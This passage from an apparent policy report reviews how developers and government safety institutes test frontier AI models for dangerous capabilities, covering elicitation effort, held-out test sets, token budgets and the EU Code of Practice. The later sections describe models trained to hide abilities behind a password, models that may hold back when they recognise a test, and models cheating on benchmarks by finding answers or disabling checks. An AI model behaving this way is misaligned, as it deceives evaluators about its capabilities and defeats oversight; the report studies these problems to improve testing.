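If a new model seems far from any threshold, the Forum accepts a modest rise in scores over an earlier model without deeper testing. This saves effort, but small rises add up. Suppose the last model tested in depth scored 40% on a biology benchmark, and each of the next five scores 4 points more than the one before. The fifth model scores 60%, although each rise was modest. A developer can catch the total rise by always comparing new models with the last one it tested in depth. The Forum says many developers may also set in advance a rise in scores, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment, but it doesn't give a figure for either.

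Comparing models also requires benchmarks hard enough that the models don't all score near 100%, because such scores can't show which model is more dangerous. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Models were close to completing many other public cyber benchmarks too.

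#### Looking for a missing skill

A bottleneck assessment uses the same reasoning as NIST's subtasks. If novices can't make a pathogen because they lack laboratory skill, they still can't make one with a model that can't supply that skill, however well it answers other questions. One remaining bottleneck is therefore enough to clear a model.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways this can go wrong. The experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, or a new tool may remove the bottleneck after the model is released. An attacker may also combine models. If one is good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out, each could pass alone even though the pair would fail.

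The evaluator also has to decide how well a model must do before the bottleneck is gone. A common reference point is human expert performance. If novices using the model perform "well below expert level", developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert ability. But it doesn't define "well below". If experts solve 80% of a set of laboratory problems and novices with the model solve 60%, two firms could reasonably disagree about whether the bottleneck remains.

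#### Simulating the attack

A threat simulation can take the form of an uplift study in which novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with harmless materials. Analysts can then combine the measured uplift with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack. With invented figures, suppose that 10,000 people have the means, one in 1,000 of them tries each year, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%:

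10,000 × 0.001 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2 extra successful attacks a year

That is one every five years. If only one in 10,000 tries, it is one every 50 years. The 2-point rise comes from the experiment, but the number of people who try is largely a guess, and changing that guess here changes the answer tenfold. The Forum acknowledges that no method for this step has general support and that any approach involves "significant judgment in the face of deep uncertainty".

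The experiment can overstate the risk, because participants receive a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. It can also understate the risk, because a small study can miss an effect, or the model might help more in a slightly different scenario.

### How hard to try, and when

The report repeats the Forum's earlier advice that evaluators match their elicitation effort to that of a realistic attacker. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety training, while a less capable one would rely on easily available tools and common jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). This advice is clearer than NIST's draft, which gives evaluators two competing goals.

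The report lists what it calls "common good practices" for doing this:

- Keep a version of the model that seldom refuses, and perhaps train it further in the dangerous skill.
- Work with the staff who did the final stages of training, since they know how to get the best results.
- Separate faults that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt, from real limits of the model.
- Leave room for better techniques after release, or treat the result as valid only for a limited time.

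Evaluators should also check that a low score reflects inability rather than refusal or deliberate underperformance. If a model improves only slightly on an earlier one, the developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation instead of repeating all the work.

These instructions are useful but set no minimums. The Forum does not specify how many attempts, tokens or staff days to allow, how large the margin should be or when a result expires. It has since identified test language as another choice that affects scores. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that tests run only in English may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages.

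The timing of tests depends on the danger. A model that might help unskilled criminals mostly becomes a concern once many people can use it, so developers can test for this close to release. Deception and autonomous action may cause trouble during training, and a capable adversary could steal an unreleased model, so developers should test for these risks earlier. Some firms exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, but not specialised ones such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Firms may also watch benchmark scores during training for unexpected jumps. If early results suggest minimal risk, they may give trusted partners limited access while testing continues.

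#### Where the firms differ

Most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that practices otherwise vary considerably. Reaching a threshold triggers a set of required safeguards in some safety frameworks and a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards in others. Some firms appoint extra reviewers to challenge the method, and firms differ in how they organize decision-making. Firms also run and score the same benchmarks differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

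Some developers may write down their questions, scoring rules and statistical plans before testing begins, to guard against bias. The Forum considers doing so sometimes "undesirable", because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. That problem is real, as the faulty grader in CORE-Bench showed, but it is a better reason to let evaluators amend a plan than to go without one. If they recorded each change and the reason for it, readers could see whether the change came before or after a worrying score.

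### Thresholds that sound alike

In the April 2025 report, the Forum acknowledges that it has given no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need safeguards. It discussed thresholds the following month in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). All six members had adopted some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. Members described the help required as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum noted that developers still had to judge what those words meant.

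Developers also measured uplift against different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's was 2023-level online resources, and Amazon's was other publicly available research or tools. Suppose novices complete 20% of a task with the 2021 tools, 25% with the 2023 resources, 45% with today's best alternatives and 50% with a new model. The model's uplift is then 30, 25 or 5 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

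A baseline fixed at one year avoids the rising baseline in NIST's draft, but becomes less realistic with time. A current baseline isolates what one model adds, though it allows what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". The Forum left the choice open in that report and noted that developers had no standard numerical definition of severe harm.

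Two further reports in 2025 covered safeguards and third-party assessors. The latest in the series, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, appeared in February 2026. The Forum again found agreement on broad thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum recommended basing decisions on several evaluations because one result would rarely be enough, but acknowledged that developers' results were difficult to compare without standard elicitation methods. It also repeated, word for word, a sentence from the biology brief of nine months earlier saying that it was still unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold.

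### Recommendations and descriptions

Much of the guidance describes what developers do, or may do, without recommending it. This matters if a regulator or auditor wants to use the documents, because a description sets no requirement for a company to meet. The table applies the five questions to the evaluation briefs and the reports on assessments and thresholds.

| Question | What the Forum recommends | What it describes as practice | What it leaves out |
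|---|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Test the model and the finished system, in ordinary use and under attack | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | A minimum set of tests |
| Elicitation effort | Several wordings, and a specific attacker in mind | Low-refusal models, extra training and a margin for later techniques | Attempts, tokens, staff time and the size of the margin |
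| Threshold | No common level | "Significant" help to non-experts; fully automated cyberattacks | A measure of "significant" and a common baseline |
| Pass criterion | Weigh several evaluations together | Comparison with experts, plus judgement | A rule for combining results |
| Who judges? | No required judge | Separate assessment teams and named decision-makers inside the firm | An outsider with the power to reject a verdict |

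The documents also don't say how to check whether a firm has complied. A firm could read the April 2025 report, run one attempt per task with a basic scaffold, and say that this matched the attacker it had in mind.

### Should the firms write their own guidance?

One argument for the Forum is that its members have the low-refusal models, the unfinished versions from training and the staff who know how to get the best performance from them. Outsiders could not have written a realistic account of these methods alone. The April 2025 report also draws on outside work, and its sources include AISI, METR and NIST's draft AI 800-1. The Forum had already sent NIST comments on the first version of that draft in the *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024).

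Standards also depend on shared terms. Evaluators have to agree on what a bottleneck assessment is before anyone can set a minimum standard for one. The Forum's vocabulary has already spread beyond its members. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the Forum when explaining what a safety framework does. The Forum also manages a research fund, paid for by its founding members and several philanthropies, that has supported tests built by outsiders. Regulators, academics and developers can all use one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on laboratory problems.

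The argument against this is that the firms are writing the guidance that others will use to judge them. This has become more important since 2024 because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. A demanding definition of best practice could now create legal trouble for a member that falls short of it.

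The need for consensus adds to the problem, because it probably leads to guidance that every member already satisfies. For example, if five members allow ten attempts per task and a sixth allows one, all six can agree to call for "sufficient" elicitation, but the sixth has a reason to oppose a minimum of ten. The documents fit this pattern. They contain many phrases such as "some developers may", which rarely show which firms follow a practice, and their tables of thresholds include only those on which the members broadly agree.

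The Forum published the findings that its members' results are hard to compare and that their thresholds depend on undefined words. This counts against the harshest version of this criticism, that the Forum only wants to make its members look good. As with the commitments and laws, immature science may explain the undefined thresholds, but it doesn't explain the lack of a common format for reporting attempts, tools and token limits. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page includes "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among its aims, but the general protocol is not yet in its list of publications.

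A formal standard may supply some of this. In September 2025, the *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered the Forum's consensus and its members' expertise to NIST, which was outlining a standard on AI testing. INCITS, an American committee that develops information technology standards, has a separate project on managing risks from frontier AI, called INCITS 594. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from government, universities and civil society to contribute alongside industry, so firms outside the Forum and critics of its members can argue for minimums that the members would not have chosen. If the committee adopts any minimums before January 2028, Illinois's auditors will have something more definite to check than "appropriate testing".

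## What do the safety institutes' protocols specify?

The most precise public instructions for running a test come from government safety institutes. They test models that others built, often against a deadline, so they need written rules on how much effort to put into a test and what to record. An auditor could check compliance with several of these rules, such as the one against practising on the questions used for the final score. The institutes give much less guidance on interpreting scores.

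### UK AISI's first year of testing

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* appeared in October 2024, about a year after the institute's launch. Staff wrote it to start a discussion and avoided firm recommendations. They thought the science was "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a model was safe.

The institute was piloting three tiers of testing because it had little time to examine a model before release. The first tier was automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggested that the model was relevantly more capable than the best earlier ones, staff did manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, which took another week or two. The third tier could last several weeks and include uplift studies.

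If the automated tests in the first tier missed one dangerous model in five, those models would not be examined further, however good the later tiers were. UK AISI called it an open question how far one tier's results could substitute for the next tier's. It had also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about its ability in the others.

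Evaluators adjusted prompts and settings, gave models extra training or tools, and tried to get around the models' safeguards. By their own estimate, they still had "a long way to go" before they could claim to achieve what a determined attacker might.

The institutes' boldest aim was to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and "clearly define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". That would have been a pass criterion. Their later guidance is much better on how to run a test, but it doesn't contain a pass criterion.

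### An elicitation experiment, step by step

UK AISI has also standardised how its teams run elicitation experiments. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. But evaluators' methods were often inconsistent, and what worked on one model or task often failed on another. The institute therefore gave its teams a checklist, under which researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

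An international network of institutes later set numerical values for part of this. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions two months later, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, gives full guidance to third-party evaluators who run automated tests.

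The network recommends that evaluators divide their questions, or items, into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically the other 20 to 30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the tuning is over.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions about why laboratory experiments fail and wants to know how well a model can answer them. The evaluator writes down what the test should measure and why, then randomly assigns 4 questions to exploration, 72 to tuning and 24 to evaluation.

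With the 4 exploratory questions, the evaluator reads every answer in full. Two are correct, but the grader has rejected them because the model added an explanation after the answer. The evaluator now knows what to fix first, and starts a log of every setting tried. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Run | What the evaluator changed | Items | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
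| 1 | Nothing (baseline) | 72 tuning | 22 correct, 31% | Compare later runs with this |
| 2 | Clearer instructions on answer format | 72 tuning | 28 correct, 39% | Keep |
| 3 | Worked examples in the prompt | 72 tuning | 27 correct, 38% | Discard |
| 4 | More reasoning before each answer | 72 tuning | 37 correct, 51% | Keep |
| 5 | Nothing further | 24 evaluation | 11 correct, 46% | Report this score |

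Run 3 is worth recording even though it failed, because a reader who sees only the final 46% cannot tell whether the evaluator tried three changes or three hundred. A low score after only three changes is weak evidence that the model can do no better. The network wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also asks them to record whether safeguards were on, how many times they ran each item, how much reasoning they allowed and which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers. The state laws do not expressly require this record.

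The evaluator may still find a fault during run 5. If a tool has crashed, it is reasonable to repair it and run the set again, because the crash isn't evidence about the model. But improving the prompt at that point would turn the evaluation set into a second tuning set, and the evaluator would need new questions to get an unbiased final score.

### Why practice questions cannot give the final score

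The network calls tuning and reporting results on the same test items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, because the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 25 items, and that all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone will spread their scores. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that spread, is:

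√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 25) = 0.10

If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

0.50 + 1.87 × 0.10 ≈ 0.69

The evaluator picks the highest-scoring prompt and reports 69% for a model whose accuracy is 50%. If the threshold were 60%, the evaluator would almost always wrongly conclude that the model reaches it. Each prompt has about a 21% chance of getting at least 15 of the 25 items right, so the chance that at least one of the 20 prompts does so is about 99%.

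In practice, similar prompts tend to fail on the same hard items, so picking the best one inflates the score less than it would if their errors were independent. More items also reduce this bias, though the best of 20 equally good prompts would still score about 61% on the 72 tuning questions. Only fresh questions remove the bias. On the 24 evaluation items, the winning prompt would again score 50% on average, because its luck on the tuning set does not carry over.

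Some prompts are better than others, and the part of the gain that comes from a better prompt also appears on the evaluation set. Evaluators are right to choose the best prompt, because an attacker would look for it too, but it is a mistake to report the score they used to choose it.

Reserving 20 to 30% of the questions for evaluation requires a large question set. With 24 evaluation items, the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 30% to 70%. An evaluator who wants it to be no wider than 10 points either way needs about 96 evaluation items, and therefore 320 to 480 questions in total. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322. The network acknowledges in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with 1,000 questions does not need to use 700 for tuning.

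When a question set is small, machine-learning researchers often hold out a different part of it in each round of testing, so that every question is used for tuning and also serves once as an unseen test item. This takes more work because the evaluator has to repeat the tuning each round.

A separate evaluation set guards against overestimating a model, but a developer testing for a dangerous capability has more reason to underestimate the model. The log protects better against underestimation, because anyone who reads it can see if it records few attempts.

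### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

The network built its guidance on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published on 30 January 2026 and took comments on until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, and the network's July document still refers readers to the draft.

NIST wrote the document mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently evaluate models. Its nine practices cover defining the objective, choosing benchmarks, designing, running and debugging the test, analysing the results, and stating claims with suitable qualifications. The document is voluntary, like everything the institutes have published on method.

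One of its design principles is that results should be comparable, which can conflict with eliciting a model's best performance. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40% with the same prompt, one that suits A. With a prompt tuned for each, A scores 62% and B scores 65%. The first comparison ranks the models mainly by how well one prompt suits them. The network's solution is that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models when they want to know what each can do. That is usually the aim when testing for dangerous capabilities, since attackers do not have to use a standard prompt.

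Researchers at Princeton University objected that NIST's draft concentrates on accuracy. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, in which they ran each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. An agent often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another under identical conditions. The draft treats the number of runs as a balance between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

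They were mostly concerned about companies that might rely on an agent, but repeated runs also matter for misuse, because an intruder gains from retrying only if a model's failures vary from run to run. Five runs per task, unlike a single run, are enough to distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time.

NIST also suggests publishing results for individual items, and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers used transcripts from a customer service test to find incorrect charges and refunds that the final scores would not have shown.

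### Which accuracy is the evaluator measuring?

NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a benchmark percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the potential items similar to those.

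Suppose a benchmark has 25 questions, and that a model always answers the same 15 correctly and always fails the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. Running the test a hundred more times would only confirm it. But the 25 questions are a sample of the many that somebody could have written, and for that wider set the uncertainty is large:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.19

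The interval runs from 41% to 79%. The model exceeds a 50% threshold on these 25 questions, but its accuracy on the wider set could be above or below 50%. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even though the evidence does not show a difference in generalized accuracy. For a dangerous capability, generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant measure, because a criminal will not ask the benchmark's questions. If a requirement asks only for "accuracy", an evaluator can report benchmark accuracy with a very narrow uncertainty interval, and a reader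 may mistake it for generalized accuracy.

The NIST authors also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. If a model's ability is 1, p is about 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and about 27% on a question of difficulty 2. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it uses information that a simple average discards. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals from the same data. The assumptions can be wrong, but the method offers some ways to check them.

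In the analysis of 22 models, the difficulty that question writers had assigned to questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. This matters for cheap screening tests, where an evaluator argues that a model that fails an easier task will also fail at the crime. The task has to be easier for the model, and human judgements of difficulty may be a poor guide to that.

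Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If those questions are all written laboratory problems, the statistics cannot show what happens when a novice attempts the physical laboratory work.

### What a bigger budget reveals

UK AISI's research on computing budgets gives the best public evidence of how much elicitation effort can change a result. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests by the institute and Irregular, an AI security company. Each ran part of its private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025, with limits far above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in a model's exchange with its tools. Both used software that condensed a model's earlier work so the model could keep track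 of a long attempt.

Larger token budgets helped older models, but helped newer ones more. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million adds about 22. The next 5 points require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

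The researchers noted that all the tasks were in cybersecurity and that they had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, although they had enough to establish the trend. They also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold.

Later AISI tests found similar gains on software engineering tasks, where raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The tokens needed also grew with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for judging danger. A fixed limit can also distort forecasts. Among models released over the previous year, the length of cyber task that the best could handle grew about 60% faster when AISI measured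 it with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to set a small budget. At the 50 million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. That may be expensive for a small outside evaluator, and the network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

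Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With invented figures for 100 attempts at each budget:

| Tokens per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $100 | 2 | $50 |
| 20 million | $400 | 20 | $20 |
| 50 million | $1,000 | 25 | $40 |

Raising the token budget at first produces many more successes, but later it mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong, so the cost per success starts to rise. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens, where that cost is lowest, would miss a fifth of the successes available at 50 million. A ransomware gang that expects a large payment would be willing to spend $40 instead of $20. The lowest cost per success therefore helps predict what ordinary criminals will find worthwhile, but it is less useful for finding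 the most that a model can do.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still increases what a model can do. This could eventually give evaluators the stopping rule that NIST's misuse-risk guidance and the Forum's reports lack.

### Models that hide what they can do

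More computing helps only if the model uses its full abilities. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to perform poorly unless a prompt contained a password. They hid some models' abilities with an existing method and others' with a new one meant to resist elicitation. Because the researchers knew what each model could do, they could check whether an elicitation method had revealed all of its abilities.

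The researchers compared better prompts, direct changes to a model's internal activity, and further training as ways to recover a hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered it from both kinds of model, while changing the internal activity did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered the ability of the more resistant models. The researchers concluded that evaluators should use further training where they can.

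The experiment shows that a thorough search with prompts can fail completely to reveal a hidden ability. It does not show how often ordinary models hide abilities, because the models tested had been trained to do so. An evaluator who did not know about the hidden ability would see a low score that no new prompt improved, and would probably take it for the model's limit. Outside evaluators are at a particular disadvantage because they often cannot train the model themselves.

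Separating the tuning items from the evaluation items would not expose the problem either. A model that holds back on one set will also hold back on the other, so its scores on both will be similarly low.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also perform differently when details such as an oddly tidy computer network or an obviously invented company name suggest that a task is a test. The institutes' network treats this as a threat to external validity, because real use will probably lack those cues. If a model states during a test that it thinks it is being evaluated, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it might affect them.

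Scores can be hard to interpret when a model mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks. It mentions a possible test in 40 of them and succeeds in 10 of those, or 25%. It succeeds in 80 of the other 160, or 50%, so its combined score is 45%. The model may have held back when it noticed the test, or it may have done its best on every task and the most artificial-looking ones may be harder.

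An evaluator could remove the cues from the 40 tasks and run them again. If the success rate rose from 25% to 50%, the cues would be the likely cause of the lower rate, unless the changes had made the tasks easier. If the rate stayed at 25%, the difficulty of the tasks would be the better explanation, unless the model had recognised the tests from cues that the evaluator missed.

Test awareness is harder to detect when a model doesn't mention it. The network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and describes how to measure this as an open line of research. Evaluators therefore have a rule for reporting what a model writes about being tested, but no agreed way to adjust its score for awareness of the test. If a model is good at telling tests from real use, a low score on a dangerous capability is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years ago.

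### Cheating and refusals

Models can also score too high by cheating. They may look up a benchmark's answers online, find a solution file left on the test computer, or switch off the checks meant to catch mistakes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Other faults lower scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. In the laboratory example, the model failed 13 of the 24 evaluation questions. If 3 of those failures were refusals, excluding them would raise its score from 46% (11 of 24) to 52% (11 of 21). The model would then pass a 50% threshold, but only if someone had read the transcripts and found the refusals.

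The network recommends reading the transcripts of test runs, especially runs that failed or looked strange. When there are too many to read, a second AI model can scan them for cheating, refusals or remarks about being tested, once people have checked its accuracy on a sample. The network also recommends keeping the full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. An auditor could use those labels to see whether a developer had repeated its final test, without disclosing it, until it got the result it wanted.

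### What the guidance leaves out

The network limits its document to existing automated tests of models, built by others. It excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, assessments that need subject experts, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of agents are also outside its main scope, although many of its practices apply to them. The excluded work includes much of the evidence that matters most for assessing dangerous capabilities, such as AISI's simulated attacks on corporate networks.

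Work on some of these gaps has started. Several institutes ran a joint exercise on testing agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading on cybersecurity. They focused more on method than on the models' results because earlier exercises had shown, in words quoted by AISI, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". NIST took comments until October 2026 on AI 200-2, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems. On 24 November, it released its draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the federal government's new name for AI.

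Interpreting results is also outside the document's scope, and no work under way at the network would obviously fill that gap. The evaluator in the laboratory example can follow every recommendation and report a score of 46%, an interval from about 26% to 66%, and a full log, but still have no guidance from the document on whether 46% should delay a release.

There are good reasons not to set a single threshold for acceptable risk. The network's members would find it hard to agree on one, and an evaluator's skill in measurement gives it no special authority to decide. The document also has to serve companies choosing a model for ordinary business. In one of its examples, an employer using software to screen job applicants must decide whether missing a good candidate is worse than interviewing a poor one. No single threshold could suit both that employer and a government worried about biological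 weapons.

The institutes could ask evaluators to set a pass criterion without choosing it for them. The network already expects evaluators to state, before they begin, why they are running a test and what it should measure. It could also require them to state which result would change the decision, and whether they will judge that result by the estimate or by the upper end of its uncertainty interval.

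## How much of the method does the EU Code of Practice supply?

Under the safety institutes' guidance, an evaluator can finish a test without deciding what result would delay a release. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must set out in writing how they will make that decision, and they may not release a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The chapter also covers elicitation, staff, time and outside evaluators, so it addresses all five questions. But many of its answers depend on the words "appropriate" and "state of the art".

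### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and it came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and California's law.

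The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the *Safety & Security Chapter* online with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Given the chairs' estimate, some signatories probably have no model that the chapter covers. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

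Article 55 binds both Meta and the signatories, but Meta must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code also affects companies that did not sign, because it informs how the Commission assesses their alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* by GovAI, a research organisation. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

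### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains the rules for evaluations. They apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the EU market and again after certain changes. Quicker tests during development, such as automated benchmarks, do not have to follow these rules.

The first rule is that evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The glossary gives examples of how a signatory may show each. For internal validity, the signatory might use large enough samples, repeat runs under different conditions, and keep test questions out of the training data. For external validity, it might document how the test environment differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it might give the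 AI Office its code and elicitation techniques, or have a third party repeat the test.

These are good examples, but evaluators still have to decide what "large enough" means. Take an uplift study of a laboratory protocol that 25% of novices complete without a model. If the company would worry only about a rise to 55%, it needs about 38 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a rise to 40% would already be worrying, the usual formula gives a much larger number for each group:

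(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, or power. The glossary mentions power but does not specify how small an effect a study must be able to detect. A company that regards only large effects as dangerous can therefore justify a small study.

#### The research behind the three requirements

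The wording closely follows *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper that Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote partly for the experts then drafting the Code. They proposed the same three qualities and pointed out that one set of hard science questions gave noisy results over ten runs even when the phrasing stayed the same. They also criticised Meta's safety tests of its Llama 3 model. Meta had measured whether the model complied with harmful requests but had not accounted for users cheaply removing its safeguards through fine-tuning.

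Paskov and colleagues proposed a fourth quality, portability, which means that different organisations can run the same test on their own systems without much extra engineering. The final Code does not require it. The AI Office would struggle to repeat a test that works only on the developer's own infrastructure, even if it is reproducible in principle.

They also thought rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, so they wanted a taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. This taskforce would have been part of one of two advisory bodies set up under the Act. The Code instead has a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories established and the AI Office chairs. It is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently, and its members have an interest in how strictly the AI Office interprets the Code.

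More detailed advice exists outside the Code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code's final text, collects practices for benchmarks and uplift studies from fields such as psychology, economics and biology, and arranges them by stage, from design to documentation. Appendix 3 does not require signatories to use them. Shared tools for uplift studies were still emerging in March 2026, when *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on interviews with 16 practitioners. The solutions it documented included standard task libraries and testing infrastructure with recorded versions, both of which would make a study easier to repeat.

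### Elicitation that matches the attacker

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating a model's abilities and the risk that the model hides them. The techniques listed include extra computing power while the model runs, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that other members of the Frontier Model Forum use it too. The signatory may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

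The signatory's elicitation must also meet two minimums. It must at least match the abilities of the potential misusers in the signatory's risk scenarios, and it must match the model's expected use. For example, if the signatory plans to sell the model inside a coding agent, or knows that customers use similar models that way and can't exclude it here, evaluators need to give the model equivalent tools.

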